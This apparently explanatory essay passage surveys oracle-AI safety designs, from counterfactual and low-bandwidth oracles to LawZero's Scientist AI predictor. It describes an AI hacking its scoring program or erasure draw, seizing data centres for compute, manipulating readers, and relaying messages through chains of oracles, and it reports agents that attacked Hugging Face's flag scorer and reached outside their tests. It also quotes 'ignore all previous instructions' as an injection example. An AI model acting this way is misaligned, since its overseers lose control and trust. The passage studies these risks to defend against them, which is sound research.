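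Other researchers classify actions by how easily someone can undo them, which is closer to relative reachability. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites Krakovna and colleagues. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's actions before they happen, giving less credit to actions the agent can only partly make up for and none to actions with external side effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't make an irreversible action easier to undo, so developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel. Many tools carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory.

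Like relative reachability, a check based only on reversibility would allow an oracle to rent a thousand servers, because the oracle could cancel them all with one command.

### Answers that are meant to have large effects

People consult an oracle because they want to act on what it tells them. If it forecasts a poor harvest, the government will import grain, which may keep millions of people from going hungry. An oracle penalised for this impact therefore scores better by giving a useless answer.

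Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest solution is to leave the answer out of the comparison. If the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off, another device prints a random message, which has some tiny chance of being the same as the AI's answer $O$. The penalty compares the two worlds in which that message appears:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|.$$

A participant in the 2012 discussion proposed much the same thing, comparing the oracle with a program that sits idle and then prints the oracle's answer. The ministry imports grain in both worlds, so the imports don't count. The researcher's break-up also happens in both, so there is nothing to offset. But the data centre changes hands only in the world with the oracle. This comparison matches the definition of a side effect as any change other than the delivered answer.

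Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel" because the penalty doesn't apply to anything the oracle achieves through its answer. The oracle could still cause the bank run or recommend that the ministry buy an enormous computer.

They suggest two ways to limit this. In the first, an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock did best. The penalty compares worlds in which the owners announce success. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand, so the AI has to bring about a world that could also have arisen by luck. This method works better for stock picks than for proofs, because a random message has practically no chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis.

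The second method uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can supply the right coordinate with almost no impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can detect that the other is running. It also works only if people know beforehand which large effect they want, and a ministry that asks for a forecast usually doesn't know yet how it will use the answer.

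## An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

If an impact penalty leaves the answer out of its comparison, the bank's oracle can still cause a run by publishing 99%. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to remove the incentive to influence readers. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could print would persuade people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then print that message whatever the question.

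Switching the oracle off without reward before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate readers, but also its incentive to give a good answer. To solve this, Armstrong and O'Rorke propose the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

### How the erasure works

In the bank example, the procedure has four steps:

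1. The newspaper asks for the chance of a run this month, and the oracle records an answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose it does so one time in a hundred.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero. Only then does the newspaper print the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the month to end, checks whether there was a run and scores the answer.

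Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of erasure, $o$ the answer, $F$ the outcome and $S(F,o)$ a proper score, which rewards the oracle for reporting what it believes. The expected reward is

$$E[R] = \varepsilon \, E[S(F,o) \mid \text{erased}] + (1-\varepsilon)\times 0.$$

The oracle can increase its expected reward only by improving its score in cases where nobody reads the answer. In those cases, the answer cannot affect the outcome. A message that panics depositors or persuades someone to open the box would work only if someone read it, and the oracle gets no reward when that happens.

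Suppose the bank has a 3% chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast. Under the logarithmic score, an answer of 3% scores about −0.13 on average in the erased cases, and an answer of 99% scores about −4.47. Multiplying both by $\varepsilon$ shrinks the difference but doesn't change the order, so the oracle now answers 3% instead of 99%.

### When the unread world is the wrong one

The answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, so it leaves out how readers react. When the answer is 3%, this hardly matters, because the low figure reassures depositors and the actual chance ends up between 2% and 3%.

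Publishing the forecast matters more if depositors are already nervous. If the chance without a forecast is 60%, the oracle answers 60%, and printing this sends more people to the bank, raising the chance to, say, 65%. Suppose the newspaper asks again the next morning, before anyone has calmed down. The chance without a new forecast is now 65%, so the oracle answers 65%. If the newspaper keeps asking every day, the figure climbs towards 99%. The bank probably fails, even though the oracle never gains anything from the run.

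The size of the error therefore depends on the question. The ministry can safely ask about this year's harvest once the wheat is in the ground, because reading the forecast won't change the yield much. A forecast of next winter's grain price is less reliable, since the ministry may import grain after reading it. Erasing a forecast can also have an effect, because readers may react to the empty space where it usually appears, and the oracle has to allow for that.

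Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer. In the earlier outbreak example, officials impose distancing whenever the forecast probability is above one half, so no published forecast can come true. A counterfactual oracle answers that an outbreak is almost certain, the officials act, and there is no outbreak. Although the forecast was wrong about what happened, it described what would have happened without a warning. The drawback is that one time in a hundred the draw erases the warning and the outbreak goes ahead.

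Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the error in a small experiment with 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a published forecast ran from 0 to 25. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased unread. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not in the cases where the forecast was published. For a company that would have earned 6, it forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Under this rule, every profitable company earns 30% more than the trained network forecasts. The experiment shows how much the design reduces accuracy, but it doesn't test safety, because this network couldn't plan to influence anyone.

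The design also restricts what people can ask. The automatic system must be able to score an erased answer, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and that answer could influence events in the usual way.

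### Separating the incentive from the ability

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each decision, uncertain fact and reward, and arrows from causes to effects. The paper first removes arrows that carry useless information into the decision. If a chain of the remaining arrows leads from a fact to the reward, the system may have an incentive to control that fact. The system can control the fact if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to the fact.

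In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, the answer affects the state of the world because people read it, and the state of the world affects the reward because it determines whether the answer was right. The system therefore has both an incentive to influence the world and a means of doing so. The random draw of the counterfactual oracle always cuts one of the two arrows:

| | Does the world affect the reward? | Does the answer affect the world? |
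|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | Yes | No |

When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens, so the oracle has no incentive to change anything. When the draw erases the answer, the oracle would still score better in a more predictable world, but its answer can't make the world more predictable because nobody reads it.

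Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on the diagram being accurate. They also assume that the system is perfectly rational and reasons about causes in the ordinary way. Their diagram of the oracle has a single decision, the choice of an answer, so a system that can also decide what to do while working out the answer needs a different diagram.

### Choosing from a short list

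Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The oracle must choose from a list, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange, that its makers have checked for dangerous messages. If they can't check every message, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous one and allow only shorter answers.

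For a list of $n$ shares, the reward for naming the one that turns out to rank $r$-th over the next week might be

$$\frac{n-r}{n-1},$$

which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst. People read the answer before the week is over, so the oracle can still make its choice come true if investors buy whatever it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer stays the same after people hear it. A bank run is about the worst subject, because an oracle limited to "run" and "no run" could turn an unlikely run into a likely one with a single word.

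Joining short answers can make them dangerous. Suppose the makers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released. For the same reason, the reward must depend on only one question, or a single oracle could spread such a message over many answers.

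Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't limit what it does while choosing one. "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" needs only a one-bit answer, but a machine could still convert the solar system into computing hardware to get the answer right.

### One bit about a proof

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Yudkowsky and others, takes this restriction about as far as it can go. Alice keeps adding precautions, and Bob finds ways around them. She puts the oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation and limits its answers to a few bits. She then suggests asking it which of two policies would be better for humanity. Bob replies that if the designers got the oracle's goals wrong, it could use even that answer to steer the world towards a hostile AI, and nobody could check.

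Alice's final version doesn't require people to trust the oracle's goals. People choose a theorem in advance. The oracle searches for a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics, and passes any proof it finds to a simple checking program. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody sees the proof. A 1 means that a valid proof exists, whatever the oracle was trying to achieve. People learn little from a 0, because the oracle may have failed to find a proof or withheld one.

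Bob agrees that this might work but says it is useless, because he judges the oracle by whether it could save the world from other AI systems. He thinks it would have moved MIRI's research forward by a week or a month at most, since most of that work is finding out which theorems to prove. A mathematician would still find the machine extraordinary, and Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead.

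The restriction also allows more than it appears to. A commenter on the entry compares the machine to a program that decides whether a puzzle has a solution. Users could ask whether any solution starts with 1, then whether any starts with 11, and so on until they had the whole solution. If the oracle sometimes declined to answer, it could influence which solution they reached. The checker must also be free of errors. Sarma and Hay (2017) warn in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that a larger AI system might exploit defects in mathematical software to manipulate its users.

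Alice uses the Riemann hypothesis as her example of a theorem, and only the sealed chamber would stop her oracle from seizing more hardware to prove it.

### A contest for useful questions

On 31 July 2019, in *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to the two kinds of oracle. To show how indirect such questions have to be, he described a funder with a million possible safety projects to choose from. A low-bandwidth oracle names one team, the funder supports that team and another picked at random, and the oracle earns its reward if its team does better over the year.

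Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020) awards the $350 prize for counterfactual questions to Wei Dai. The best entries asked the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One entry had it predict the most highly rated posts on a research forum over some future period. If the draw erases the answer, the researchers write their posts as usual, and a program scores the oracle on how closely it matched them. Otherwise, the researchers can read the predicted posts without writing them first. Wei Dai, who had suggested predicting crime, shared the other $350 prize, for low-bandwidth questions, with a user called William_S, who had suggested criticizing plans.

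A further $150 went to the user cousin_it for finding a flaw. He had suggested asking for the message that people would most want to send back to themselves from a week ahead. But the people writing that message might have just read one from a week further on, and so on through a long chain of oracles. A hostile AI that arose at the far end could pass instructions back to the present. As a partial remedy, commenters proposed not using week-ahead oracles for a week after any erasure. This breaks the chain, though an AI that arose within the week could still send a message back one step.

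Questions like these also make computing power more useful to an oracle. To predict next year's research, it has to model the researchers, what they read and what they say to one another, and it could use almost any amount of hardware to keep improving that model.

### Supervised learning on randomly chosen questions

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the counterfactual oracle in terms of supervised learning, in which developers train a system on questions paired with correct answers, called labels. An erasure means that the draw has chosen this question for training. The outcome supplies the label, a program measures the distance between the label and the oracle's answer, and training adjusts the oracle to reduce that distance. Developers already train systems in much this way. The unusual requirements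 are that the oracle's answer must not influence the label, that training continues while the oracle is in use, and that the draw takes place after the oracle has answered.

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the researcher Paul Christiano had explained the benefit of a late draw. Developers normally collect their training data first and use the system afterwards, by which time the world may have changed. If any question might turn out to be a training question, and the system can't tell which, training questions can't differ noticeably from the others, so a system that does well on one group should do well on the other. But the system learns slowly. A newspaper that asks one question a day, each with a 1% chance of erasure, gets three or four training examples a year.

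Wei Dai thought it was wrong, or at least misleading, for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs safe. The oracle might predict, for example, that a hostile government or AI will one day control the labels, and give answers that suit that government or AI. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than a good score on the current question.

In the comments on Wei Dai's post, another reader worried about several groups running such oracles independently. Suppose two newspapers each have one, and both publish 99% for the bank. When the draw erases one newspaper's answer, the other still prints 99%, depositors still panic, and the erased answer scores well. Each oracle would be learning from outcomes the other had influenced. The reader proposed that all the groups share a single random draw, so that their answers are all erased at the same time.

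### Computing power and the erased answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that containment is perfect, so that the oracle can affect the world only through its answer. Erasure controls who reads the answer, not what else the oracle might do. Suppose the ministry's oracle could raise its expected accuracy score from 0.90 to 0.95 by taking over an idle data centre. With a 1% chance of erasure, its expected reward rises from 0.0090 to 0.0095. The gain is tiny, but the oracle gives up nothing to get it, so it takes over the data centre. Burning the wheat and forecasting zero would also still raise its reward, because the wheat is gone whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

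In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the oracle now has a second decision, what to do while computing, with its own arrow to the state of the world. Erasing the answer doesn't remove that arrow. The incentive they found in the erased case was harmless while the oracle had no way to act on it, but it becomes dangerous once the oracle can affect the world as it computes.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in roughly the position of an oracle whose answers are all erased. Software scored the flags they submitted, so they had no reader to persuade, but most of them joined the attack to learn how that software worked. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee requires a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. The random draw that decides whether an answer is erased needs the same protection. An oracle with a positive score would gain by making sure every answer is erased,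 and one whose best possible score is zero would gain by making sure none are.

An erased forecast may also not be scored for months. If the oracle is still running during that time, it can infer that its answer will be scored, because it would otherwise have been switched off. Designers can avoid this by shutting the oracle down whether its answer is erased or read, since the scoring program can run without it.

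Other designs could fill some of these gaps. Armstrong and Levinstein's impact penalty can cover everything except the answer, and erasure covers only the answer, so the two complement each other. Combining erasure with a penalty for computing takes more care. The oracle in the earlier example, which was penalized for energy use, did best by using 1,000 MWh and accepting a 1.25% chance of error. If accuracy counts only one time in a hundred but the energy penalty applies every time, the oracle stops at 10 MWh, with a 5% chance of error. The designers would have to apply the penalty only when the draw erases the answer, or make it a hundred times smaller.

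Alex Turner, who co-developed attainable utility preservation, made the general objection in a comment on Wei Dai's post that the scoring program is a physical system in the same world as the oracle. Making it hard to hack is therefore the containment problem again, with a system inside that is still "looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai at first thought that the right training would solve this. If the oracle's goal were to reduce the real distance between its answer and the label, not the number the program reported, it would have no reason to hack the program. He then noticed that such an oracle could also reduce the real distance by breaking out of its box and changing the label. He concluded that designers need a system that tries to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence over the label, even when it does. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure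 that training could produce one.

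## A predictor trained without regard to consequences

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build something close to the system Wei Dai wanted, which would be accurate but act as if it had no influence over the outcome. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls the design the Scientist AI. The central part of the design is a predictor that learns from a fixed record of the past and never earns a reward for what its predictions bring about.

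Containment, impact penalties and erasure all allow for an oracle that has a goal, and are meant to make the goal harmless or keep the oracle from acting on it. The Scientist AI is safe only if an oracle can be capable without such a goal, and people have disagreed about that since at least 2008.

### Whether answering takes a goal

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that an oracle would need goals to decide how to think, although people who propose one usually say it wouldn't need any because it would just answer questions. It would have to plan what to learn, pick out what matters in its data and select one answer from all the possible ones. Superintelligent answers are a tiny fraction of what a computer's memory could contain, so finding one takes powerful optimization.

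He thinks people overlook this because they don't notice their own goals. Someone who answers "7:30" when a friend asks the time doesn't feel they are pursuing a goal. But they earned the money for a watch, bought it, and learned as an infant to turn their head to look at things.

The watch example also provides a reply to him. A watch has no goals, even though almost no arrangement of cogs tells the time. The watchmaker did the optimizing beforehand. Developers could likewise do the optimizing during training, so that the finished oracle follows a fixed procedure. This works well for harvest forecasts, which are similar from year to year. It works less well for proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows in advance which steps lead to a proof, so the oracle has to choose between approaches as it works.

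In a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for machines more like the watch, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route, displays it and leaves the driving to the user. A tool AI would similarly use its data to calculate which action does best by some measure, then show people the result. In 2019, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended work on oracles against the complaint that agents will always be more useful. He pointed out that people could ask a limited oracle how to build a better oracle, or a safe agent, and make the changes themselves.

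### How training could produce a goal

Even if developers set out to build a tool, training might produce a system that chooses actions for their consequences. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022), a post on LessWrong, considers a predictor trained by gradient descent on past data. Nobody acts on its outputs during training, so it can't learn manipulation there. But it makes thousands of small choices every second, such as which inputs to attend to, which calculations to do first and whether to keep working or give an answer. Training has shaped all of these choices to improve accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to hack its own hardware and get more resources, the post argues, it would naturally use that ability to improve accuracy too. The post offers no fix for this problem, and a footnote adds that the conclusion is only a default assumption.

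One commenter thought the post assumed what it had to prove. The commenter argued that training on past data would weaken any part of the predictor that began making slightly worse predictions to make later ones easier, because training penalizes the worse predictions and gives no credit for the later ones. The author replied that a clever predictor would behave perfectly during training and pursue its goal afterwards. The commenter answered that a predictor that worked perfectly in training and then crashed or displayed a picture of a paperclip would pass just as easily. The commenter added that a goal-seeking predictor would have to go through a stage in which it sometimes mistook training for real use. Its predictions would then get worse, and training would correct it.

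The commenter seems right about manipulation, but the argument doesn't extend to computing power. Taking extra processors doesn't require making a worse prediction now. A predictor that managed to use them during training would immediately predict better, so training would reinforce the behavior that obtained them. The main protection is that an ordinary neural network can't obtain them, because it performs the same fixed series of multiplications on every input and none of these is a request for more hardware. The post suggests that a predictor might hack its computer by modifying its own activations, the numbers that pass through the network. But gradient descent works by small improvements, so it could hardly find such a hack unless a partial version already improved predictions. A system that can run commands, as OpenAI's agents could in 2026, has much easier ways to get more computing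 power.

### Knowing what is missing

In one online exchange, a critic of oracles made a related argument: a system can't answer difficult questions without learning, and can't learn well without asking what it knows, where the gaps are and how to fill them. The critic considered these questions closely related to the thought that it could answer faster with more computing power. They doubted that anyone could train a system to ask the questions without also having that thought, and asked for a training scheme that would do it. The other participant had none, and said they lacked the intuition that oracles were dangerous.

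The two thoughts probably can't be separated, but they may not need to be. A harvest model can report that its forecast for the northern provinces is poor because it has no rain gauges there, and it could estimate the chance that ten times as much computing would halve its error. Both are predictions that the ministry can use to decide what to buy. The danger begins when some part of the system compares possible actions by how much they would improve the forecast and carries out the best one.

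*The Scientist AI*, an overview of LawZero's design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system without such a part. Suppose two theories fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would look for an experiment to decide between them, but the Scientist AI averages over both. If one theory gives a new fungicide a 90% chance of saving the wheat and the other gives it 10%, the answer is 50%. The system has no drive to spray a test field to find out, so it has no reason to interfere with the crop. Its answer is less informative as a result, and a ministry that wants a better one has to run the trial itself.

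### Separating facts from claims

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor, $Q$, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$, and returns a probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the probability is 0.05.

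Training pushes $Q$ towards a particular set of probabilities, the Bayesian posterior:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ observations, and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The prior covers an enormous range of causal models of the world and favours those with shorter descriptions. Updating on the data gives more weight to models that explain them well, and the result is the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate this posterior and don't depend on what the answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor or its computing power is too limited to approximate the posterior closely.

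Before training, a process called contextualization labels direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It turns nearly everything else into a record of who said what, and when. A weighbridge reading of 41 tonnes of wheat is stored as a fact, while a minister's promise of a record harvest becomes the fact that the minister made this promise in May. Whether the harvest will be a record is a separate, hidden variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability.

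This is meant to stop the predictor from picking up human goals. A language model that learns to continue people's writing also learns to write what an ambitious engineer would write, including requests for more servers. The predictor instead learns that engineers make such requests and tries to infer why. LawZero expects the same treatment to weaken attacks that hide commands in text, since the predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words.

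Outside science and mathematics, however, most records are claims, so the predictor seldom sees a plain fact about, say, politics. The designers therefore make it consider "X is true" as one possible explanation whenever someone has claimed X. They assume that it will give "X is true" the ordinary meaning, because that meaning best explains many different records at once. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a recorded talk, named this as a likely trouble spot when someone in the audience asked what might fail. He has arguments that the meanings won't drift, but couldn't completely rule it out. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.)

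### Training that ignores what predictions cause

Even if facts are perfectly separated from claims, the predictor might learn to steer events. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

The designers propose consequence invariance, a rule that the training signal must not depend on what the predictions cause. Training may penalize the predictor for departing from the posterior, but may never reward it because releasing its answers led to a good result, or to an easily predicted one. The reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's agents for reaching outside their tests would break this rule. Developers would also break it, though more mildly, if they released two versions of a predictor and kept the one whose forecasts turned out better. That practice is very natural, and a company would find it hard to give up.

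Bengio says that if training counted errors made after release, the predictor would have an incentive to bias its predictions so that engineers gave it more computing power. To prevent this, he requires that the predictor have no two-way interaction with the world during training, and that training not reward it for anticipated interactions, such as those it expects to reduce its future errors by influencing people. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks. Developers may add data on what happened after release to a larger dataset, but only for a later training run.

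Bengio and colleagues also define the property formally. Take a relabelling $\sigma$ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

for every such relabelling. They prove that the posterior has this property. They require the same symmetry of the training objective, so that it can't favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

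Their example is a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. Publishing a forecast influences the move, so any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor with a hidden preference for the number 5 would push the counter right from below 5 and left from above it. Invariance rules this out because left and right are mirror images, so any pull towards 5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. Invariance still allows a pull towards zero, which is its own mirror image. It is unclear how much invariance protects against steering towards events with no obvious mirror image, such as a bank run. Bengio and colleagues say the protection depends on how many symmetries the predictor's query language can express, but they do not analyse this.

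In the bank example, a separate program called the Scaffold decides what the newspaper prints. It can query the predictor about what would follow from printing each possible forecast, and so find the self-consistent ones, 2%, 50% and 99%. The predictor treats each announcement as an outside intervention, not as evidence about the past. The Scaffold then has to choose among the self-consistent forecasts by a written rule that people can inspect. If the rule is to take the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, it prints 2%. As with Heitzig's set-valued oracle, the predictor doesn't make the choice, but it must still predict what would follow from announcements that nobody makes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making such predictions accurately is an open problem.

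### Withholding harmful answers

The Scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. People specify a harmful event $H$ in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of $H$ if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If the difference reaches a threshold, the Scaffold prints "noprediction" instead of the answer. In LawZero's hypothetical example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the 55% figure.

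The difference is measured in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.7.

A dishonest predictor could defeat the guardrail by understating the harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore define the risk of a predictor by what would happen if the Scaffold relied on it for every answer, as judged by the honest posterior:

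$$a_H(Q) = \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{guarded answers}) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{no answers}).$$

A predictor is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ is above a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, which people choose.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training starts from random network settings, and chance affects it along the way, so it could produce many different predictors. The safety theorem limits the probability that it produces a dangerous one:

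$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the predictor is dangerous after $t$ steps of training. Bengio and colleagues define the terms on the right by sorting predictors into narrow bands by training error, so that those in each band are about equally far from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the settings are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

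After $t$ steps, the dangerous fraction of any band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times its starting fraction, and no starting fraction exceeds $R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that at most one in a trillion predictors in any band is dangerous at the start, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most a thousand. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a billion. If training could multiply the fraction by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The difficulty is in showing that both the starting fraction and the multiplier are small.

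Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and $H$ is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. For $H$ to occur, the guardrail would have to wrongly pass 100 bad replies to each user. If a predictor had a 1% chance of making each error, independently of the others, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

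Errors in real networks aren't independent, though. A network that underrates one kind of risk will underrate it in every conversation, so a single fault could produce all 10,000 errors. If one network in a hundred had that fault, the chance of getting all 10,000 errors would be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues correctly note that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but applying the theorem without independence requires some other reason to think $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny.

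The paper's appendix offers a geometric reason. For each band, it bounds the dangerous fraction after training by

$$\exp\left[K(t) + K^{\mu} + \ln N_H - d\,\Psi\right].$$

$d$ is the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and $\Psi$ measures how unusual a harmful pattern of errors is for each of those ways. The bound shrinks as their product grows, and it increases with the other three terms: $N_H$ is the number of different harmful patterns, $K^{\mu}$ measures how far the random starting settings favour them, and $K(t)$ measures how far the features that guide training happen to point towards them.

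Suppose a predictor's errors across a million queries point in a random direction, and 10,000 of those queries bear on the harm. On average, 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000, and by the appendix's formula, the chance that at least 2% does is below $10^{-849}$. But the calculation again treats every direction as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors could stop being rare if they lie along the directions in which networks vary most easily, as errors from a single widespread fault would.

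They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training that ignores consequences has no signal pointing towards harm. But if the 2022 post is right that accurate, general predictors tend to pursue accuracy by any available means, training for accuracy would favour goal-seeking predictors even without a signal about consequences, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be very large. If the commenter is right, it could stay small. The theorem doesn't settle this older dispute, but it turns it into a question about a quantity that researchers could try to estimate.

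### What else the argument assumes

The bound formally needs little beyond a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$, but it would be of little use without several further assumptions. The training error must reach its minimum only at the posterior. The prior and the dataset must be neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to make the honest answers steer events. The dataset must also contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers, because the theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities rather than the true ones.

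The honest posterior must also be safe with the guardrail in place. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee this, because small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole deployment and dividing it among the answers.

Finally, the network may have knowledge that it can't express, and that knowledge might include a hidden goal. The predictor's slower mode helps a little because it has to give its reasons as statements that people can check. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so it can't carry a plan from one query to the next, and it can't treat training and real use differently unless something in the query, such as a date, distinguishes them.

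### Who decides how much the predictor computes

Bengio and colleagues mention computing power mainly as a limit on accuracy, since a larger budget brings the predictor closer to the posterior. They take the budget as given and don't specify who sets it or whether the system may request more.

The design permits a safe arrangement in which the computing used per question is capped. In its fast mode, the predictor answers with one pass through a neural network, which uses a fixed amount of computing. In its slower mode, a second component, the Explainer, proposes sets of intermediate statements that bear on the question, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates their probabilities and averages the results. More sets usually give a better estimate, so something has to determine how many to use. If the Scaffold always uses 100, the computing per question has a known ceiling, and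 no part of the system gains by raising it. A machine built this way would give its best estimate for the Riemann hypothesis and stop, however uncertain the estimate was. If a learned component chose the number of sets and its training rewarded only accuracy, it would have the same incentive as the Riemann machine to keep going.

Whether the guarantee covers resource acquisition depends on how the system acquires the resources. Bengio and colleagues list resource acquisition among the harms that $H$ could describe, giving the example of a system that causes economic, computational or political resources to concentrate in one actor's hands, possibly its own. The theorem would apply, for example, to a predictor whose misleading answers persuaded a ministry, over many months, to buy it an enormous computer.

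The definition of a dangerous predictor doesn't cover a machine that takes over a data centre while working out its answer. The risk $a_H(Q)$ is the difference between the chance of $H$ when the Scaffold releases guarded answers and the chance when it releases none. Suppose the machine has a 5% chance of seizing the data centre during its calculations, whatever the Scaffold does with the result. The chance is then 5% in both cases, the difference is zero, and the predictor counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that no predictor is dangerous by their definition if the system's outputs can't influence $H$. They regard this as harmless, which is correct only if the machine has no other way to influence $H$.

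The mathematics treats the predictor as a function that turns a query into a number, so the predictor can affect the world only through its answers. This is a reasonable description of a plain neural network on an ordinary server. But in that case the fixed calculation prevents side effects of computing, and the theorem adds protection against misleading answers.

### A predictor inside an agent

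That description no longer fits once the predictor is part of a larger system that can search the web or run programs. Bengio and colleagues allow this, but say that designing an agent with tools is beyond the scope of their paper. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes agentic systems built on the predictor from the guarantee, as well as deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. It describes agents as a subject of current research.

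The paper sets conditions for using tools. A tool call has to reduce the error on the current question, its result may enter the predictor only as information, and the call must not train the predictor to steer the world. If a learned component chooses the calls, it should be judged by how much they improve the match to the posterior.

These conditions would rule out burning the crop, at least if the predictor's target is the harvest as the existing evidence describes it, but they wouldn't rule out taking more computers. Either renting a thousand servers or breaking into them reduces the error on the current question. A component trained to choose whichever calls reduce error most would satisfy the paper's measure of success by doing either. The OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026 was also just trying to answer its question.

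The guardrail might stop such a component, since the Scaffold can query the predictor about the harm of any proposed action, including a request for servers. Designers would have to include unauthorized computing in $H$, and the Scaffold would have to check every call. The system would then depend on penalties and permissions much like those for any other agent, though its assessment of consequences would be more trustworthy if the predictor is honest.

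### What LawZero has built

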